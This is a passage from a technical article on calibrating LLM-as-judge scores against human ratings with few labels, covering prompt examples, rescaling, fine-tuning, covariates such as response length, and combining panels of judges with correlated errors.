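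Choosing one example per rating may be part of the problem, because such a set shows what each rating means but not how often people give it. If 80% of human ratings are a 5, a prompt with one example of each rating doesn't show this, and may even suggest that the five ratings are equally common. A correction fitted to a random sample of labels reflects these frequencies. However, the sample that Maia Polo and colleagues put in the prompt also reflected them, and the gain was still small.

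Some of the benefit of examples may have little to do with human judgment. Lail and Markham tested judges on RewardBench 2, where each question comes with one correct response and three worse ones. The judge rates each response from 1 to 10 and succeeds if it rates the correct one highest, with no tie. As a reference point, they added to the prompt one scored response to a different question. The judge model itself had assigned that score, so the example contained no human rating.

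With one rating per response, the best example added to the prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8%, and an example from an unrelated category helped about as much as most of the others. Averaging eight ratings per response gave an accuracy of 81.5% without the example and 81.7% with it. The researchers conclude that the example mainly made the judge use the scale more consistently, which averaging does better. A test of human-rated examples should therefore also include the same examples with the judge's own scores. If both versions help equally, the human labels would be better used to fit a correction.

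### A study where examples did better

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about rescaling and examples. They studied answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. People scored each of the 405 answers in the test set 0, 1 or 2 for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The team compared the methods using three open-weight judges with 24 to 32 billion parameters: Sarvam-M, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse.

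As examples, they used up to three human-rated items per language and quality, at most 36 labels in total. They also fine-tuned the same models on 5,683 human labels for other questions. They measured the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores, pooled over the four qualities. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relation.

| Judge | Raw | Examples in the prompt | Best fine-tuned version |
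|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 0.106 | 0.184 | 0.127 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.124 | 0.166 | 0.164 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.098 |

Examples noticeably improved the first two judges but barely helped the third. All the correlations are low. The 405 answers have four scores each, so the standard error of a correlation is roughly 0.025 to 0.05, and perhaps higher because several answers respond to the same question. Sarvam-M's gain is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

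Mukherjee and colleagues tested rescaling on versions of Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 that they had already trained on both ratings and preferences. For each of the four qualities, they fitted a line that turned the judge's score into a predicted human score, then measured the correlation on the remaining answers. They repeated this with 500 random fitting sets of each size.

| Answers used for fitting | Sarvam-M | Gemma 3 |
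|---|---|---|
| None (no rescaling) | 0.136 | 0.154 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 40 | 0.112 | 0.109 |
| 80 | 0.131 | 0.132 |
| 160 | 0.144 | 0.150 |

Rescaling on 20 answers reduced the correlation by more than a third. With fewer than about 40 answers, the 95% range over fitting sets included zero. Rescaling on 160 answers raised Sarvam-M's correlation only slightly above its starting point and left Gemma 3's just below its own. Neither came near the 0.184 that Sarvam-M reached with examples in the prompt. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore advise putting human-rated examples in the prompt and say that rescaling does not help.

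### Why rescaling lowered the correlation

Rescaling scores with a positive-slope line can't change the Pearson correlation for any one quality, because the correlation doesn't depend on a scale's units or starting point. Rescaling could therefore lower the result only if it changed how the four qualities' scores compared with each other when pooled, or if the fitted slope was negative, which would reverse the judge's ranking.

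Negative slopes must have been common, because the judges' scores correlated so weakly with the human scores. If the true correlation is 0.13, the fitted slope has the wrong sign in about 28% of samples of 20 answers, 21% of samples of 40 and 5% of samples of 160. The correlations in the table rise with the number of answers roughly as this would predict. Requiring the slope to be at least zero, as Afrin and Shihab do, would prevent the reversals. A prior centred on a positive slope would make them rarer.

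The result is a good reason to be cautious about fitting an unrestricted line to a weak judge, but it doesn't show that recalibration fails at its main purpose. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the effect of rescaling only by correlation, whereas Maia Polo and colleagues measured cross-entropy, calibration error and accuracy. Those measures can improve greatly while the correlation stays the same.

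A worked example shows how. Suppose a judge's scores have the same average as the human scores, 1.08 times their spread (about the average that Mukherjee and colleagues found after training) and a correlation of 0.13 with them. In units of the variance of the human scores, the judge's mean squared error is

1 + 1.08² − 2 × 0.13 × 1.08 = 1.89

Rescaling with the best possible line reduces the error by 48%, to 1 − 0.13² = 0.98, but leaves the correlation at 0.13.

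However, predicting the average human score for every answer would give an error of 1.00, so the judge accounts for only 0.02 of the improvement. Nearly all of it comes from no longer trusting the judge's scores, as on the tasks where van den Burg and colleagues' correction gave a constant answer.

Examples in the prompt can make the judge distinguish between two responses that it used to score the same, which a correction based on the score alone cannot do. In the terms of the first section, examples can supply missing information, while the correction repairs wrong probabilities. For Sarvam-M, the examples added little information. Raising the correlation from 0.106 to 0.184 would lower the error after ideal rescaling from 0.99 to 0.97.

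The findings are therefore compatible. A correction fitted on a few dozen labels can help a lot when a judge's scores are informative but badly scaled. If the scores are barely related to human ratings, the correction can only move them toward the average, and the analyst has to change the judge or its prompt to get better results.

It's also unclear how much better any judge could do on the health questions, where GPT-5.5 reached a correlation of only 0.123. The ratings came from 15 annotators, but the dataset doesn't record who gave which rating, so agreement between people can't be measured. On a separate set of questions with three raters each, Mukherjee and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 to 0.47 between two people's scores, depending on which quality they were rating. If agreement on the health questions is much lower than that, the judges may be closer to the best achievable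 correlation than they seem.

### Fine-tuning

Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned judges on 5,683 labels, far more than most users of an LLM judge can collect, but this gave no clear advantage over putting 36 labels in the prompt. Averaged over the three judges, the correlation was 0.13 with fine-tuning and 0.12 with examples. The comparison slightly favours fine-tuning, because the researchers trained two or three versions of each judge and picked the one with the highest correlation on the test answers, but used only one set of examples.

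Fine-tuning mostly changed the spread of the judges' scores. The raw judges' scores had about a third of the human spread, and the fine-tuned judges' had slightly more than all of it. On accuracy, the fine-tuned spread was more than twice the human spread, and on completeness the average correlation fell from 0.134 to 0.079. A fine-tuned judge can therefore need recalibrating as much as a raw one, and the labels for that have to be separate from the training labels.

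Training Sarvam-M on human data and putting three examples in its prompt gave a pooled correlation of 0.184, the same as the untrained model with examples. The combination improved on the raw judge for all four qualities, whereas examples alone left completeness about the same.

The models in this test were small compared with commercial judges, and only one was designed mainly for Indian languages. A model that already understands the task better might learn more from each label. But with only 50 or 100 labels, fine-tuning would have to be many times more efficient than it was here to compete with a two-parameter correction.

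### Rewriting the instructions

Labels can also guide changes to the judge's instructions, though some improvements need no labels. Before collecting any ratings, Lail and Markham wrote one sentence for each category of question and added it to the prompt. For mathematics, for example, the sentence told the judge to check whether the steps of the answer are correct. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.7% with one rating per response, and from 81.5% to 83.6% with eight. Unlike the scored example, the sentence still helped after averaging had removed most of the noise. Using both gave 82.6%, no better than the sentence alone.

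However, detailed instructions don't guarantee agreement with experts. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu et al., 2026) gave four judges 224 answers from high-school mathematics exams, along with a model solution and a step-by-step marking scheme for each problem. The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Plus, gave the same mark as the expert on 38% of the answers. A second human grader, using the same scheme on 50 of the answers, matched the expert on 82%. The disagreement between judges and experts is therefore much too large to be explained by noisy human marks.

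Mao and colleagues examined the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the expert's by at least two marks. In 26 cases, the judge and the expert differed over how severely to penalize an error, and the judge often gave partial credit where the marking scheme allowed none. In another 20, the judge was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual layout.

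A correction based only on the judge's mark corrects errors like these poorly, because it can't separate a student who earned 8 out of 12 from one who was given 8 but should have received 5. A rule in the prompt against partial credit in such cases, or an example of such a case, could in principle lower only the second student's mark. The analyst has to test whether it does, because the marking scheme was already in the prompt and the judge didn't follow it reliably.

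Labels are most useful here for finding such patterns and for checking whether a new rule helps. An automatic search over prompts uses the labels more heavily, because it runs the judge on the labelled items again for each candidate prompt. The winning prompt's score on those items will be too high, for the reason given in the previous section. With only a few dozen labels, comparing two or three prompts that differ for a good reason makes more sense than comparing hundreds of paraphrases.

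### Dividing labels between the prompt and the correction

An analyst can use prompt examples and a fitted correction together, but each needs its own labels. The judge may copy the human rating of any item in its prompt, so a correction fitted on that item would overstate the judge's reliability on new items. Changing the examples also changes the judge's scores, so the analyst has to fit the correction again.

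An analyst with 100 labels could reasonably put five to ten of the labeled items in the prompt as examples and use only the rest for fitting and testing. The analyst runs the judge on the remaining items twice, with and without the examples, then fits the same correction to each set of scores by cross-validation and compares the cross-entropy on held-out items. This shows whether the examples improve on the correction alone. In van den Burg and colleagues' tests, the examples added almost nothing beyond what the correction achieved.

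If neither version of the judge predicts the human labels better than a guess based only on how often each label occurs, more labels for the same correction are unlikely to help much, and the money would be better spent on a different judge or clearer instructions.

Twenty labels are too few to split, so it is safer to use them to fit a correction with one or two parameters and a sensible prior, which can stay close to the raw judge when the labels are uninformative. The effect of putting a handful of examples in the prompt is much harder to predict, as Mixtral's fall from 69% to 12% shows, and 20 labels are enough to detect only the largest failures.

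## When covariates help and when they hurt

A covariate such as response length lets a correction distinguish between responses that the judge scored the same, as the citation feature did in the first section's example. But the analyst has to estimate a coefficient for each covariate from the same few labels, and a bad estimate makes the predictions worse.

### The covariate term in Bridge

The full Bridge model adds d covariates to the relation between the judge's latent score and people's:

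Zˡ = βZʰ + γ₁X₁ + … + γ_d X_d

Solving for the human score gives

Zʰ = (Zˡ − γ₁X₁ − … − γ_d X_d) / β

The analyst computes Zˡ from the judge's probabilities as before, then fits the ordinal regression to the human labels with the covariates as extra inputs. Each covariate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a pairwise comparison, each covariate is the difference between the two responses' values.

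The coefficient for length is the change in the judge's latent score when a response is one standard deviation longer but people like it just as much. A negative value means that the judge rewards length less than people do, though it may still give longer responses higher scores.

In the example from the section on fitting, the first response had a judge's latent score of 2.20, with β = 2 and human cutoffs of 0.2 and 1.4. Suppose γ for length is −0.5 and the other values stay the same.

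| Length of the response | Human latent score | Corrected probabilities, lowest to highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.10 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.43 |
| One standard deviation longer | 1.35 | 0.24, 0.27, 0.49 |
| Two standard deviations longer | 1.60 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.55 |

All three responses have the same score from the judge, yet the correction now ranks the longest one first.

### Forty-seven features and six judges

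Maia Polo and colleagues used this model to look for systematic differences between people and six LLM judges. They started with 47 features of the responses. Simple programs computed most of them, including readability scores and the numbers of words, bold words and connecting words such as "however". GPT-4o-mini rated the rest, such as clarity and creativity, from 0 to 5.

Many of these features overlap, so the researchers grouped correlated features and replaced each group with its first principal component (the weighted sum that captures the most variation in the group). They merged groups until no two components had a correlation above 0.7, which left 31 covariates for BigGen Bench and 37 for Chatbot Arena. The grouping doesn't use human labels, so an analyst can do it on all the responses without leaking label information into the test.

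On Chatbot Arena, three covariates were significant for all six judges after an adjustment for testing many features at once.

| Covariate | Range of γ over six judges | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Text length | −2.05 to −0.54 | People valued it more |
| Creativity and engagement | −1.27 to −0.32 | People valued it more |
| Bold text | 0.25 to 0.77 | Judges valued it more |

On BigGen Bench, the length coefficients were also negative for every judge, from −0.83 to −0.39. All six judges gave less credit for positive wording than people did, and four overvalued code blocks. The creativity gap did not appear there. Its coefficients were between 0.02 and 0.09, and none was significant after the adjustment.

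Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that visitors to Chatbot Arena often play with the models, while the judges had no instruction to value creativity. This explanation fits the three GPT judges but not the three open ones, whose prompt for that dataset mentioned creativity and novelty. The open judges were also instructed to favor concise answers, which could have contributed to their lower scores for long responses, but the GPT judges showed the same pattern without that instruction.

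They also split the Chatbot Arena questions into technical and non-technical ones. No difference between judges and people was significant for the technical questions. For length, this is probably because the sample was smaller, since the coefficients were within 15% of the non-technical ones for four of the six judges. The length results therefore don't support the idea that judges and people diverge mainly on matters of taste.

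The features leave out some likely causes of disagreement. They describe only the response, not the question. The original list includes a rating for factual accuracy, but none of the final groups includes it.

### Noisy judges can seem to undervalue length

The size of a covariate's coefficient, γ, depends on how well the judge's score predicts human ratings. The regression estimates a slope of 1/β for the judge's score and −γ/β for each covariate, and γ is the covariate's slope divided by the score's slope, with the sign flipped. If the judge's score is a weak predictor, 1/β is small and γ is large. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4.1-nano's coefficients for length, creativity and bold text were all three to four times GPT-4.1's, which may reflect a weaker judge rather than three stronger biases. −γ/β is more useful for comparing judges because it is on the scale of the human ratings.

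The sign of γ can also mislead. Bridge's equation for Zˡ has no term for random error, so it attributes the judge's entire latent score to human preference and the covariates. Suppose people's latent score is the sum of length and one other quality, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The judge gives both the same weight as people do, but its reading of the other quality includes random error with the same variance as the quality itself. The best prediction of the human score is then half the judge's score plus half the length, so β = 2 and γ = −1. The negative γ makes the judge appear to undervalue length, even though it weighs length as people do.

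If the judge gives length 1.5 times the weight that people do, and all the quantities are normally distributed, the judge's latent score is higher for the longer response in 76% of pairs, compared with 75% for people's latent score. The fitted γ is still negative, at −0.5. This could explain why ten of the twelve judges in the multilingual study of response pairs chose the longer response more often than people did, while every judge in the Bridge study had a negative length coefficient.

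Maia Polo and colleagues tested their method on artificial biases. They subtracted a known amount from GPT-4o-mini's latent scores for responses with headers, lists or bold text, and the coefficients moved by exactly that amount. But GPT-4o-mini also produced the "human" ratings in that test, so it included none of the usual disagreement between a judge and human raters. The researchers describe the coefficients from real data as associations rather than causal effects, and advise caution if the model omits relevant features.

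When the goal is to predict human ratings, response length belongs in the correction if it improves on predictions from the judge's score alone. This is true whether the judge dislikes long responses or is just inaccurate.

### The conflict with length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic leaderboard on which a judge compares each model's responses with a baseline model's. Its length-controlled version removes the effect of length from the scores, on the assumption that judges favour long responses too much. Its developers argue that this brings the results closer to human preferences, which seems to contradict the negative coefficients above.

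The choice of judge doesn't explain the conflict. Maia Polo and colleagues repeated their analysis with GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's main judge, and its length coefficients were also negative, at −0.49 on BigGen Bench and −0.90 on Chatbot Arena. They think the results differ because AlpacaEval's developers looked at scores for whole models, while Bridge uses ratings of single responses. They consider single-response ratings more direct and reliable.

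Both findings could be true. People might usually prefer the longer of two responses, while a model that pads all its answers still ranks higher with the judge than with people. To predict single ratings, an analyst should therefore estimate the length effect from labels of single responses, because a length penalty taken from a leaderboard could push the predictions in the wrong direction.

### What each covariate costs

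There is a simple rule for the cost of an extra parameter. Let I be the information that one label provides about a coefficient. Near the best value, an error of e in the coefficient raises the expected cross-entropy by about ½Ie². With n labels, the variance of a maximum likelihood estimate is about 1/(nI). The average increase is therefore

½I × 1/(nI) = 1/(2n) nats

The information cancels out, so a useless covariate adds as much estimation error as a useful one. A covariate is worth including only if it lowers the cross-entropy by more than 1/(2n). The last column of the table compares this rule with an exact formula for the squared error in linear regression with 31 normally distributed features.

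| Labels | Cost of 1 covariate (nats) | Cost of 5 | Cost of 31 | Exact cost in linear regression, relative to the large-sample rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.013 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 5.7 times |
| 80 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 1.7 times |
| 320 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.05 | 1.1 times |
| 2,200 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 1.0 times |

With 2,200 labels, about the size of Bridge's training pool for BigGen Bench, 31 covariates need to contribute only 0.007 nats to be worth including. With 80 labels, they need to contribute 0.19 nats. The citation feature in the first section contributed less than that, 0.17 nats, even though it separated responses with a 95% approval rate from those with a 45% rate.

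The rule understates the cost when labels are few because it assumes that the estimates are close to the best values. With 31 covariates and 80 labels they often aren't, and an estimate that is much too large produces confident mistakes, which cross-entropy penalizes heavily. Separation also becomes likely, meaning that the model splits the approved items from the rejected ones perfectly and its fitted coefficients grow without limit. If the labels were coin flips, a model with 31 covariates, the judge's score and an intercept would do this in half of all samples of 66 items and in almost all samples of 40.

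### A covariate can be useful before it is significant

If the true coefficient is b, leaving the covariate out increases the expected loss by about ½Ib². This exceeds 1/(2n) when b is larger than 1/√(nI), which is the standard error of its estimate. A covariate therefore improves predictions on average when its true coefficient is larger than one standard error, while the usual 5% significance test requires an estimate about twice the standard error.

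For a yes-or-no rating with an approval rate of about 70%, I is roughly 0.2 for a standardised covariate that is unrelated to the others. Including a covariate with a coefficient of 0.5 on the logit scale then helps more than it hurts above 20 labels. For a coefficient of 0.2, the threshold is 125 labels. The test needs about four times as many labels to detect either coefficient half the time.

Significance tests on small samples are a poor way to choose covariates. Maia Polo and colleagues repeated their analysis on random subsets of the data and checked how many of the effects found in the full datasets were still significant at the 10% level.

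| Share of data used | BigGen Bench: effects recovered | Chatbot Arena: effects recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 8% |
| 25% | 23% | 38% |
| 50% | 60% | 46% |
| 75% | 79% | 69% |

Ten percent of the data is still roughly 270 labels for BigGen Bench and 500 for Chatbot Arena, more than most users of an LLM judge will have. At this threshold, a test flags about one covariate in ten even if none has an effect, so recovering 8% to 14% is hardly better than chance. On Chatbot Arena, only a third of the effects that were significant in the 10% sample were also significant in the full data. An analyst who kept only the significant covariates would lose most of the real effects and overestimate many of those that remained.

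### Bridge with and without covariates

Maia Polo and colleagues also compared the predictions of three versions of each judge: raw, corrected by Bridge without covariates, and corrected with them. Most of the improvement over the raw judge came from the correction without covariates. Adding covariates lowered cross-entropy further on both datasets but raised accuracy noticeably only on Chatbot Arena.

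They don't state how many labels they used to fit these versions. If they used the whole training pool, fitting the covariates added less than 0.01 nats to the expected loss, which almost any real effect would have outweighed. In that case, the comparison is no reason to expect the same gain from 80 labels. They left the covariates out of their main test, which used 20 to 320 labels.

Covariates can change predictions for single items a lot even when the average gain is small. For the judge Selene 1 Mini on Chatbot Arena, adding covariates considerably changed the predicted human preference for some pairs of responses. An analyst who uses the correction to decide which items a person should check may therefore benefit more than the average gain suggests.

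### Rubric scores as covariates

An analyst can ask the judge for several scores instead of counting words or bold text. SAJA, a method from Kola and colleagues, uses a single prompt to get scores from 1 to 5 for qualities such as accuracy, coherence and helpfulness, and an overall score. A small model fitted on human labels, which they call a calibration head, then predicts the human rating from these scores. They tried several heads, from linear regression to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

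The results were best on SummEval, the set of news summaries, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Prediction of the overall human score | Spearman correlation | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw overall score | 0.60 | 1.46 |
| Isotonic regression on the overall score | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| SAJA with broad scores | 0.62 to 0.67 | 0.45 to 0.48 |
| SAJA with detailed scores, best heads | 0.74 | 0.42 |

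Correcting the overall score alone removed most of the error but left the rank correlation at 0.60. Adding the extra scores raised it to 0.74, so they contained information about the human ratings that the overall score lacked. One expert's ratings correlated at 0.76 with the average of the other experts' ratings, so there may be little left to gain.

SAJA's full training set had about 1,200 labeled summaries, many more than the smallest Bridge tests used. With a fifth of them, roughly 250, the Pearson correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.81 for the full set and 0.70 for isotonic regression. Kola and colleagues say they kept questions separate when splitting another dataset, but they don't say they kept articles separate when splitting this one. The scores contain little information about which article a summary came from, so any resulting bias is probably small.

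On MT-Bench, a set of pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers, the extra scores helped much less reliably. The raw judge was 78% accurate. One of the six heads, a linear support vector machine, which separates the two outcomes with a weighted sum of the scores, reached 86% with the detailed scores. The other five ranged from 62% to 80% with the same inputs, and only one of them beat the raw judge. With the broad scores, all six heads were less accurate than the raw judge.

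The head with the best accuracy had a lower AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, than plain Platt scaling applied to the difference in overall scores (0.82 against 0.88). With a fifth of the labels, about 400, the head's AUROC was 0.46, worse than guessing. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so these labels cover few independent topics, and the test set contains only about 16 questions. The gain from 78% to 86% is therefore uncertain too.

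Whether covariates help depends on what they measure as well as on the number of labels. Kola and colleagues also tested five text classification tasks, such as detecting fake news, with about 20 features and only 100 training items each. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.88 over ten random draws. Features closely related to the label can improve predictions even with few labels, whereas scores for fluency or safety may add little to a judge's overall preference between two chatbot answers.

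The extra scores are cheap. Kola and colleagues estimate that scoring a million items of 500 tokens each costs $2,340 with one prompt containing all the questions, compared with $11,340 with nine separate prompts. On a dataset where they compared the two approaches, both had a Spearman correlation of 0.28 with human ratings.

### LLM-Rubric and the identity of the rater

That dataset comes from an earlier paper, *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), which used a more flexible correction. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo nine questions about conversations between a user and a technical support chatbot. Eight were about qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and citations, and the ninth was about the user's overall satisfaction. A small neural network then used the probabilities GPT-3.5 Turbo assigned to all the possible answers to predict how a particular person would answer each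 question.

For training, 24 annotators rated 250 artificial conversations, producing 741 usable sets of ratings. Correcting only the overall score, with separate adjustments for each annotator, improved the predictions significantly, but Hashemi and colleagues write that it "still works poorly". With all nine questions, the typical error in predicting satisfaction fell below 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, less than half the uncorrected judge's error. Part of that reduction came from correcting the scale, so it overstates what the eight extra questions added.

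The network also had more than 741 human labels to learn from, because each annotator answered all nine questions, for a total of about 6,700 answers. The network first learned to predict all of these answers, then trained on satisfaction alone. Asking several questions about each item is an efficient way to collect more labels, because an annotator who has already read a conversation can answer a few more questions quickly. Hashemi and colleagues also stopped the training early to limit overfitting.

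Some of the improvement came from knowing who the rater was. The network has some weights that all annotators share and others specific to each, so it can learn that one person rarely gives a 4 and another often does. These differences are large in this dataset. Kola and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.07 between two annotators' overall ratings of the same conversations. A rater's identity can therefore be a valuable covariate when the analyst wants to predict ratings from the same people, but it can't help with a rater who has no labels in the fitting set.

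### Penalties and features fixed in advance

An analyst doesn't have to choose between leaving a covariate out and estimating its coefficient freely. A penalty pulls the coefficient toward zero unless the labels provide good evidence for a larger value. If δⱼ = −γⱼ/β is the effect of covariate j on the human latent score, the analyst adds

Σ δⱼ² / (2τ²)

to the sum of the losses on the fitting set. As in the penalty for Platt scaling, τ is the standard deviation of a normal prior, here centred on 0. The judge's score should have its own penalty, centred on a slope of 1 if the analyst trusts the judge.

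The next table gives the approximate gain from 31 unrelated covariates whose true coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.2, with τ set to the same value and I = 0.2 as before. If the analyst knew the coefficients exactly, the gain would be 0.12 nats.

| Labels | Gain without a penalty (nats) | Gain with the penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.26 | 0.03 |
| 80 | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| 320 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
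| 2,200 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The penalty turns a loss into a gain at 80 labels and makes no difference at 2,200. In practice, the analyst doesn't know the typical size of the coefficients. Setting τ too small is safer than setting it too large, because the result stays close to the correction without covariates. A full Bayesian version of the regression also gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends such models for analysing evaluations of language models, partly because they isolate each factor's contribution.

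With fewer than about 100 labels, using only one or two covariates is also sensible, as is choosing them before looking at the labels. Choosing them on all the labels would leak information into the test. Length is a good first candidate because it is easy to compute and was the only covariate in the Bridge study that was significant for all six judges on both datasets. The second might be specific to the task, such as whether an answer to a medical question recommends seeing a doctor.

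### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a neural network computes to represent a text's meaning. It could in principle capture differences that nobody thought to measure. But by the 1/(2n) rule, 768 unpenalised coefficients would add 0.17 nats to the expected loss even with 2,200 labels. With fewer labels than coefficients, the regression can usually fit the labels perfectly, so its coefficients are unreliable.

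Maia Polo and colleagues write that Bridge could use embeddings given enough data and a suitable penalty, but they see no clear advantage so far. Hashemi and colleagues mention a text embedding as a possible future input to their network. With a few hundred labels, an analyst could compute the principal components of the embeddings on all the unlabelled responses and use only the first few as covariates, with a penalty. However, those components capture the main differences between the texts, which are often about topic and may have little to do with how judges and people disagree.

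### Checking whether a covariate helped

Held-out data can reveal a large loss from adding covariates but often can't confirm a modest gain. In the example above, a covariate with a true coefficient of 0.5 lowers the cross-entropy by about 0.025 nats. With 200 labels and cross-validation, the 95% interval for that improvement is about ±0.03, so a useful covariate will often look no better than a useless one. Confirming the gain would take more than 300 labels.

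The analyst can compare the corrections with and without the covariates on the same held-out items. If adding the covariates clearly raises the held-out loss, the analyst should drop them. If the difference is small in either direction, the decision has to depend on how plausible the covariates' effect was before anyone saw the labels.

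## Combining several judges with few labels

A second judge's score can also serve as a covariate. It adds information only if the two judges make different mistakes, and the analyst needs labels to estimate how much weight to give each judge's score.

### Three ways to combine votes

Suppose seven judges each approve or reject a response, and the analyst wants the probability that people approve it.

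Weighted voting gives each judge a weight based on its estimated accuracy a:

weight = ln(a / (1 − a))

The analyst adds the weights of the judges that approve, subtracts the weights of those that reject, and converts the total into a probability with σ. Judges with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60% get weights of 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41. If only the most accurate judge approves, the total is 0.94 and the probability is 0.72, even though the other two reject. This probability is exact if people approve half of all responses, each judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones, and the judges' errors are independent.

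Logistic regression estimates all the weights together. With seven judges, it has eight parameters, one weight per judge and an intercept. It doesn't require the judges' errors to be independent. If two judges always vote the same way and are right 80% of the time, weighted voting counts their evidence twice and gives a probability of 0.94 when both approve. Regression can split one judge's weight between them and give the correct 0.80.

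A pattern table estimates a separate approval rate for every combination of votes. Seven yes-or-no judges have 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns, and seven judges using a five-point scale have 78,125. The table can represent any relationship, such as one judge's approval counting only when another judge rejects.

By the 1/(2n) rule from the previous section, eight parameters add about 0.04 nats to the expected cross-entropy with 100 labels. A full table of 128 parameters would add about 0.64, nearly as much as the total cross-entropy of 0.69 from answering 0.5 every time. Real judges agree too often to produce every pattern, so the actual increase is smaller, but it's still large. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, had seven judges label chatbot responses as safe, unsafe or uncertain. There are 2,187 possible patterns, but the votes were only as varied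 as if they had been spread evenly over about 14. Even so, with 96 labels for fitting, 21% of the test items had a pattern that was missing from the fitting set.

### Judges share their mistakes

If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide roughly as much evidence as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The same correction applies to several responses to one prompt, as in the section on testing.

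*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on three datasets of short reasoning questions, using 1,000 items from each. It compared the judges' answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.33 to 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth no more than 2.6 independent ones.

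The majority vote was 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% accurate on the three datasets, while the best single judge reached 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. Kohli identified the best judge on the same items used to measure its accuracy, which slightly inflates that accuracy, but chance is unlikely to explain its 6.5-point lead on the second dataset.

Neither weighting judges by accuracy nor a related method that estimates each judge's error rates from their disagreements closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Both methods assume that errors are independent, so this result doesn't show how much a regression could help. Some of the shared errors also look correctable. On one dataset, when all nine judges got an item wrong, half of their errors were answers of "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only a sixth of all items.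 A correction fitted to the panel's output could remove part of such a bias, whereas a tenth judge would probably repeat it.

Stronger judges can have even more correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 response pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark that specifies which response in each pair is better. The three averaged 92% accuracy, with an error correlation of 0.56, and their majority vote was 93.3% accurate. Adding three Gemini models and five small open-weight models raised the effective number of judges from 1.4 to 3.8 but lowered the accuracy of the majority vote to 91.5%. The difference is only seven pairs, but it shows that reducing redundancy doesn't necessarily make a panel more accurate.

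Correlated errors also affect significance tests. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 response pairs and tested whether ten judges preferred one set of responses to the other. For one category of question, the test gave a significant result in 79% of the draws when it treated all 1,000 votes as independent, and in 52% when it treated each pair as one observation.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proposes modelling the dependence between judges. With seven judges, a separate term for each pair would add 21 parameters. If the pairwise dependence is equally strong for good and bad responses, plain logistic regression already allows for it, because the log-odds are still a weighted sum of the votes.

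### Keeping every judge or only the best

Li (2026) argues in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that an analyst with labels should keep weak judges instead of discarding them. Li's method starts with weighted voting. A judge that is right on c of n labelled items gets a weight of ln((c + 1)/(n − c + 1)), which stays near zero until the labels show that the judge is better or worse than chance. Platt scaling and then beta calibration correct the combined probability, with a penalty that discourages large changes in the beta step. An optional last step converts the probabilities into sets of answers that should include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

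Li fitted this method on a random half of each of four benchmarks, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 100 times. Most of the judges on the two RewardBench datasets were reward models, which developers train to score responses.

| Benchmark | Response pairs | Judges | Cross-entropy, all judges | Cross-entropy, five most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
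| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

The labels are the benchmarks' own answers about which response is better, so even a sound result wouldn't show how well the method predicts a particular group's ratings. Without the Platt and beta corrections, selecting judges worked better. On JudgeBench, the three most accurate judges together were right 80.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for all 38.

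Li argues on theoretical grounds that a judge that is wrong 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the analyst can reverse its answers. The weight formula reverses them automatically, giving the first judge a weight of ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 and the second a weight of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. More generally, if the analyst knew exactly how the judges' votes relate to the right answer, an extra judge could never raise the expected cross-entropy.

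With few labels, the analyst has to estimate how each judge's verdicts relate to the right answers. If those answers are split evenly between yes and no, a judge that is right either 30% or 70% of the time provides 0.082 nats of information. With as few as seven labels, this exceeds the 1/(2n) nats lost by estimating one parameter from n labels. A judge that is right 45% of the time provides only 0.005 nats and needs about 100 labels to be worth including. Both information values are upper limits if the panel already has other judges with independent errors. The analyst can therefore discard judges whose accuracy is close to 50% and keep those far below it.

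### How a cross-entropy of 0.006 could arise

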